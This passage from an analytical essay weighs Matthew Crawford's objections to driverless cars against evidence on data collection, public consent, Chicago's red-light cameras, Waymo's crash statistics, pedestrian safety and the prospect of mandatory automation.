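Crawford's claim about motive has the least support. He told the Senate subcommittee that because people don't pay a monthly fee for Alexa, they should ask what the company gets in return. Waymo's passengers, however, pay fares, and some can now also pay for a monthly subscription. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* that it gives invited passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix priority when they book and 10 per cent back in credit. If Waymo provides about 600,000 rides a week at an assumed average of $20, fares bring in more than $600 million a year.

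Alphabet, the parent of both companies, earns most of its money in the way Crawford describes. In 2024 advertising brought in about $265 billion of its $350 billion in revenue. Its accounts that year reported Waymo only as part of Other Bets, a group of newer businesses that took in $1.6 billion and lost $4.4 billion. The losses show that Alphabet was willing to wait for a return, but not whether it expected that return to come from fares or data.

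A rough estimate suggests that driverless cars would earn far more from fares than from advertising. In 2023 Facebook earned a little over $200 from each user in the United States and Canada, almost all of it from advertising. If those users spent half an hour a day on it, their attention was worth somewhat more than a dollar an hour. At that rate, Crawford's 52 minutes a day would bring in about $250 a year from each commuter, while two $20 rides every working day would bring in about $10,000. Crawford could reply that $250 each from 100 million commuters comes to $25 billion a year, and that advertising's share would grow if competition pushed fares down. Both points are fair, but they show only that advertising might later become a profitable sideline.

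Evgeny Morozov raised a similar objection to Zuboff's theory as a whole in a 2019 review in The Baffler. He argued that she explains too much by a special drive to extract data, when the ordinary pursuit of profit and market power would explain it equally well. His argument fits robotaxis. *Regulating Robotaxis* warns that a single company could come to dominate the market and abuse its position, and it recommends that regulators require transparent fares that don't vary between riders. Without such a rule, a company could use a passenger's history to predict the most she would pay. The surplus data would then help set her fare, with no advertiser involved. Waymo doesn't list setting fares this way among its uses of data.

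There is also reason to doubt how well firms can steer people. The economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that when eBay stopped buying search ads in some parts of the United States, its sales there barely changed. The ads did bring in some new customers, and a shop less well known than eBay might gain more from them. Even so, the result suggests that firms selling advertising have an interest in exaggerating their influence, and that Crawford sometimes accepts their claims too readily.

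### Ordinary cars that report on their drivers

Zuboff's theory describes some ordinary cars better than it describes Waymo's. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting drivers' precise locations, as often as every three seconds, along with records of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving. According to the commission, GM misled customers about the programme and sold the data to agencies that compile reports on consumers. Insurers used those reports to set premiums and refuse cover. A settlement banned GM from giving such data to these agencies for five years.

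This case has every step of the theory, including a buyer who pays for a prediction and uses it against the driver. All of these people were driving themselves, so having a human at the wheel did not protect them. A robotaxi passenger produces no braking data for a company to sell. Crawford's preference for old cars makes more sense here than his attack on automation, since a 1975 Volkswagen has no modem to transmit data about its driver.

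The case also weakens the defence that customers are paying, because GM's customers had paid tens of thousands of dollars for their cars. Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey reported in 2024 that Hyundai had received about $1 million for data from 1.7 million cars, or 61 cents a car. Carmakers plainly don't build cars to earn such small sums, but they sold the data anyway. Robotaxi companies could do the same, whatever their main reason for being in the business.

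### Whether people asked for them

In the 2023 interview, Crawford called driverless cars "a kind of for-profit social engineering". He cited Pew Research Center polls as evidence, and they support him. In a survey Pew published in 2022, 63 per cent of Americans said they wouldn't want to ride in a driverless car. The motoring organisation AAA found in early 2025 that 61 per cent of American drivers were afraid to ride in one and only 13 per cent would trust one.

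But people also pay for more than 1.5 million Waymo rides a month in California alone. This is compatible with the polls, because a small minority of the public can fill thousands of cars, and most people who answer national polls have never taken such a ride. Polls are a poor guide to whether people will want something they haven't yet tried. The rides also don't show that Americans want to stop driving, since robotaxis compete mainly with taxis and Uber.

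Events have also weakened the idea that driverless cars need social engineering. In 2023 The American Conservative called a major fleet "currently unimaginable" without a monumental social engineering effort. Waymo has since built such a fleet, and no state has banned human drivers to make room for it.

Crawford makes a better case about how the cars got permission. He complained that a former lawyer for Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, sat on the commission that approved the expansion of robotaxis in San Francisco. He called it a city body, but it was the state's Public Utilities Commission. This strengthens his point, because the governor appoints the commissioners and San Franciscans, who elect their own mayor, had no direct say over them. In August 2023, the commission approved paid driverless service by both companies over the objections of the city's transport agency and fire chief.

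People who never ride in a robotaxi have even less say about its cameras than passengers, who at least accept Waymo's terms. Waymo acknowledges in its policy that its cars may record faces and licence plates, and their cameras must stay on during the many miles they drive empty. *Regulating Robotaxis* points out that if a city councillor proposed a similar surveillance network for the police, there would at least be a debate first.

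## Safety rules and the safety record of driverless cars

Supporters of driverless cars answer complaints about cameras and consent by saying that the cars save lives. Crawford takes this argument seriously. In a passage quoted in Front Porch Republic, he writes that safety is "obviously very important", but that as a principle it "admits no limits to its expanding dominion" unless people weigh other goods against it. He calls the failure to weigh other goods safetyism.

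Crawford's main worry is how safety rules affect competent people. Anyone trying to reduce risk has to plan for the driver most likely to make a mistake, so the rules are designed for "the least competent among us". He thinks this is humane and right in many settings, but he expects such rules, like automation, to weaken the judgment of everyone who lives under them.

Crawford also thinks appeals to safety can hide other interests, because few people want to argue against safety. The Worthy House, a partisan right-wing blog, quotes him as writing that safety becomes "a curtain behind which various entities can collect rents" from reasonable behaviour.

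Crawford accepts that cars are safer than they were. According to First Things' *A Regime of Machines*, he calls the overall picture "messier" because drivers adjust to their equipment. A large SUV makes its driver feel invulnerable and follow other cars too closely. It also blocks the view, so the manufacturer adds a camera.

Crawford's example of safety without a rule is the German autobahn, much of which has no speed limit. In his review for UnHerd, John Gray retells how the Nazis abolished speed limits and expected a chivalrous "traffic community" to replace them, but deaths soared and the limits were back by 1939. Germans learned to drive fast safely only after the war, and Crawford concludes that such norms have to grow over time. Germany's roads are much safer than America's, but Britain, Sweden and Norway, which all have motorway speed limits, have lower death rates than Germany.

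Recent American experience also suggests that norms need some enforcement. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Reckless driving isn’t just a design problem* summarises an essay by the law professor Gregory Shill about New Jersey, where state troopers wrote 61 per cent fewer tickets than normal between July 2023 and March 2024. Crashes on the two main highways rose almost at once. In 2024 road deaths rose 14 per cent in New Jersey while falling slightly nationwide. A one-year rise in one state could have other causes, but the timing fits Shill's explanation.

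### Chicago's traffic cameras

Chicago's red-light cameras show how a safety programme can serve other interests. When Mayor Richard M. Daley introduced them, he said, "This is all about safety," according to ProPublica's *Chicago's Race-Neutral Traffic Cameras Ticket Black and Latino Drivers the Most*. Cremeens (2014) reported in *Rahm Emanuel Seeks to Quell Controversy Over Red-Light Cameras in Chicago* that the city had collected more than $400 million from over four million tickets since 2007, or about $57 million a year. Chicago had 352 cameras by then, more than any other city in the country, according to Berg (2014) in *Red-light cameras a case study in Chicago corruption, waste and failure*.

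Redflex, the company that supplied the cameras, was bribing John Bills, the city official who oversaw the programme. The payments grew with each camera it installed, which gave Bills a personal reason to want more. *With corruption accelerating, slam the brakes on Illinois red-light cameras*, by the think tank Illinois Policy, recounts that Bills and Redflex's former chief executive both went to prison. Illinois Policy campaigns against the cameras, but federal prosecutors proved the bribery in court.

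The timing of the lights raises the same suspicion. WBEZ (2022), Chicago's public radio station, checked one junction where a driver had got a ticket and found that the yellow light lasted exactly three seconds, the shortest time federal guidance recommends and less than the formula the city claims to follow would give. In 2014 the city's inspector general found that Chicago had begun accepting tickets where the camera recorded a yellow of 2.9 seconds, down from the previous minimum of three, which produced about 77,000 extra tickets worth some $7.7 million. The looser standard brought in money with no obvious gain in safety, though the inspector general did not find that the city had shortened the lights themselves.

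Crawford also claims that cameras are often placed where they will raise the most money (Daramus 2021, *Book Review*, London School of Economics). Some evidence supports this. The inspector general reported in 2013 that Chicago could not show it had chosen the junctions with the worst crashes. A 2017 Chicago Tribune investigation, cited by Illinois Policy, found that more than half the junctions where the state had approved cameras were among the safest in Illinois.

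None of this settles whether the cameras prevent crashes. Streetsblog's *Vox pulls back the curtain on scam to save lives* (2016) points out that governments also collect fines from drunk drivers and companies profit from breathalysers, yet nobody calls drink-driving enforcement a scam.

Controlled studies of red-light cameras have had mixed results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, compared cities that had removed their cameras with similar cities that had kept them. According to Streetsblog's *Suburban red light camera programs should be reformed not abolished* (2020), removal raised the rate of fatal red-light crashes by 30 per cent relative to the other cities, and the rate of all fatal crashes at junctions with traffic lights by 16 per cent.

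The journalist James Bovard, who opposes cameras, cites a 2017 analysis of Houston and Dallas. It predicted that removing the cameras would reduce crashes other than side-on collisions by 28 per cent. Many of these are rear-end crashes, which happen when a driver brakes hard to avoid a ticket. But the economists Justin Gallagher and Paul Fisher, who studied Houston, also found that side-on collisions rose once the cameras were off, and found no clear effect on total crashes or injuries.

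The Chicago Department of Transportation relies on a 2017 review by Northwestern University, which found that injury crashes had fallen by about 10 per cent at junctions with cameras, because a fall in side-on and turning crashes outweighed a rise in rear-end ones. A camera therefore probably helps at a junction where many drivers run the light, and may do harm where few do. Crawford is right about the money in Chicago, but the programme seems to have prevented some injuries.

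### Waymo's crash record

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, makes the medical case for driverless cars. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) argues that people expect machines to be flawless while accepting about 115 deaths a day on American roads. He says nearly all drivers think they are better than average, so they compare the machine with an idealised version of themselves. He thinks the benefit to public health could rival that of seat belts if Waymo's results hold as its fleet grows.

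His evidence comes mainly from Waymo, whose September 2026 figures are reported in Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). By the end of June, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It calculates that average human drivers would have had 55 more crashes causing serious injury or death over the same distance in the same places. This implies about three such crashes instead of 58, a reduction of 95 per cent. Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers would have had, but the reduction varied with the type of crash.

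| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The figures count every crash regardless of fault. This may explain why the rear-end figure improved least, since a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

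Waymo built its baseline for human drivers from police crash reports and official mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ greatly within a city. It also raised the count of injury crashes for human drivers, since the federal road-safety regulator estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to police. Without this last adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

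Other choices are harder to check. The baseline includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver in a new car. It also doesn't adjust for the time of day. Waymo's cars are empty for nearly half of their miles in California, so they have no occupants to injure on those miles. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set them off also fell by 82 per cent.

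Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used data from 56.7 million miles and also found 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at junctions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 87 to 99 per cent.

An outside study by the IIHS in July 2026 also found fewer crashes for Waymo, with 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singled out Austin as an exception, although Waymo's own figures show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash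 data for driverless cars is much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. That is a reason to distrust the exact percentages, but the reductions are so large that even a good deal of error would not erase them.

The results have also superseded an argument that Crawford's admirers used in 2020. Front Porch Republic cited a study from that June suggesting that two-thirds of crashes would still happen if every car drove itself. The study assumed that the cars would drive much as people do, but Waymo's cars drive more cautiously.

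### Deaths and breakdowns

Waymo doesn't yet claim a lower death rate, because it hasn't driven far enough to show one. At the national average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have killed roughly three people over the distance Waymo has driven. By chance alone, the number could easily have been one or six. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo has driven almost that far, but not without a death. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit an empty Waymo and other vehicles waiting at a light, killing a person in one of them.

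Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, objects more broadly in The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* that Waymo had covered only about 0.004 per cent of the distance Americans drive in a year. This is a good argument about deaths but a poor one about injuries, since human drivers would have had more than a thousand injury crashes over the distance Waymo's cars have already driven.

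Crash rates also leave out failures in which nobody gets hurt. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dead lights as four-way stops, but sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm before going ahead. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer, so cars stopped with hazard lights blinking, several at the same junction. Slotkin stresses that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions without a crash or an injury.

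He is right that the cars failed safely, but a stopped car can still delay an ambulance. Crawford complained in 2023 about driverless cars blocking emergency vehicles, and in the book he asks whether people want their freedom to move to be "contingent on the competence of large organizations". The power cut is a good example of what he meant, because a shortage of control room staff can stop cars all over a city, while a confused human driver blocks one lane.

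In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, including at least 19 times in Austin. In October 2023 a car run by Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, later closed the robotaxi business. Waymo's good record is therefore weak evidence of how safe another company's cars would be.

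### "Pretty good at driving"

In the 2023 interview, Crawford called driverless cars "an expensive solution to a non-problem", because humans are "actually pretty good at driving". Deaths are rare relative to the miles driven, which gives his claim some support. In 2024, Americans drove about 3.28 trillion miles, with about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 39,400 deaths in total. Early estimates for 2025 put the rate nearer 1.1, which would still mean some 36,000 deaths in a year.

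Americans drive more than 80 million miles for every road death, and almost every trip ends safely. But someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 780,000 miles, and at the 2024 rate one person dies for about every 107 such lifetimes of driving. Human drivers are safe per mile, but they drive so far that a small risk adds up to a very large number of deaths. "Non-problem" is the wrong word, because a machine that halved the rate would save nearly 20,000 Americans a year.

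Crawford could answer that people can become safer drivers without being replaced. O'Malley, who calls it "unarguable" that driverless cars are better drivers, cites 1,538 road deaths in Great Britain in 2025. That is less than half the American rate per mile, with people still driving. But Britain also has a demanding driving test and thousands of speed cameras, so its example supports the case for human drivers while weakening the case against safety rules.

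### Danger to people outside the car

Crawford opens his book with an account of losing control of a dirt bike. He has every right to take that risk, but drivers also endanger pedestrians, who haven't agreed to it, and American drivers kill more than 7,000 pedestrians a year.

Addison Del Mastro, who writes about cities, presses this point in a review for the Kirk Center. He admires Crawford's attack on driverless cars, but thinks Crawford writes for fellow car lovers and forgets pedestrians, cyclists and people without cars. Crawford enjoys motorists' anger when he illegally rides his motorcycle between lanes, for instance, while cyclists face the same anger at great risk and have no alternative. Del Mastro also accuses him of confusing natural dangers with man-made ones. In Del Mastro's view, climbing a mountain may test someone's character, but a city should fix a badly designed crossing.

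Crawford's answer, as Gray presents it, is that good drivers show restraint and recognise it in each other. This works best between people who can hurt each other equally, but when a driver misjudges a pedestrian, the pedestrian is far more likely to be hurt. Pedestrians benefit more from Crawford's dislike of huge SUVs, since a lighter car with a clear view is less dangerous to them. On present evidence, though, Waymo's cars protect them better still. San Francisco's pedestrians never agreed to share the streets with robotaxis, but robotaxis injure far fewer of them than human drivers do.

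O'Malley argues that a society designed around car ownership puts young, poor, elderly and disabled people at a disadvantage. He says the driver is the most expensive part of running a taxi or a bus, so automation could make both much cheaper. A village with a handful of buses a day might get several an hour, including overnight. People could then give up their cars, knowing they could still get home at four in the morning. He admits that taxi drivers would lose work, and the GMB union has called for a slower introduction for that reason.

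Driverless cars may help people who cannot drive, but so far this is mostly a forecast. Waymo serves large cities, where people already have the most alternatives to driving, and a frail passenger may need a driver's help to get into the car. Still, Crawford proposes nothing that would help a blind person as much as a driverless car could.

Daramus thinks Crawford underplays the effect of driving on the climate. He notes that SUVs and trucks were among the largest contributors to the growth of carbon emissions over the previous decade, and regrets Crawford's dismissive remarks about "carbon teetotallers". Crawford argues in the book that repairing an old car avoids the emissions from building a new one, and that the benefits of scrappage schemes may be exaggerated.

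That is true of a car that is rarely driven. But building a petrol car typically emits six to ten tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average American car emits more than four tonnes a year from its exhaust. Someone who drives an average distance and switches to a new car that burns half as much fuel would offset the emissions from building it in about three to five years. Waymo's cars are electric, although the miles they drive empty reduce some of the advantage.

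### Whether driverless cars will become mandatory

Crawford doesn't expect people to keep the choice to drive for long. In a passage quoted in The New Atlantis, he writes that the "inherent logic" of driverless cars "presses toward their becoming mandatory". Governments might require them, insurers might make human driving too expensive, or cities might reserve scarce road space for them. Elon Musk said in 2015 that lawmakers might outlaw human driving as too dangerous.

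Lawmakers have so far required driver assistance and left human driving legal. The Claremont Review of Books repeats the book's account of European rules under which new cars must have lane keeping, automatic braking and a system that cuts engine power when the driver speeds. The rules applied to new models from July 2022 and to all new cars from July 2024. They are milder than that account suggests, because a carmaker can fit a speed warning instead of a power cut, and the driver can override the system or switch it off.

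The US federal regulator proposed requiring automatic emergency braking in 2023 and estimated that it would save 360 lives a year, or about one per cent of road deaths. Compact asked whether the estimate allowed for malfunctions and for drivers who become careless because they feel protected. The regulator issued the rule in 2024, with a deadline of September 2029. Crawford is right that such requirements keep growing, but they are designed for cars with human drivers.

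No American state or European country has banned human driving to make way for driverless cars. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires driverless cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and it lets people keep driving. Singapore looks closer to Crawford's prediction. The New Atlantis quotes the futurist Peter Schwartz, who expected Singapore to replace all private cars with self-driving ones within twenty years. But Singapore has rationed car ownership since 1990, long before robotaxis were available, to control congestion.

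Crawford's argument about insurance is doubtful. He expects premiums to rise for human drivers because fewer of them would be left to share the risk. But insurers base each driver's premium on the claims they expect from that driver, and tens of millions of drivers would be enough to spread the risk. Human drivers might even pay less if the cars around them crashed less. Premiums would rise if mainly reckless people kept driving, or if courts began to treat a human mistake as negligent because a machine would have avoided it.

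The prediction about road space has more support. San Francisco closed part of Market Street, its main downtown street, to private cars in 2020, and in 2025 the mayor let Waymo use it. A resident can now ride down it in a robotaxi but can't drive her own car there. However, buses and ordinary taxis can use it too, and the city soon admitted some Uber and Lyft cars with human drivers. The restriction applies to private cars, whether or not a human is driving.
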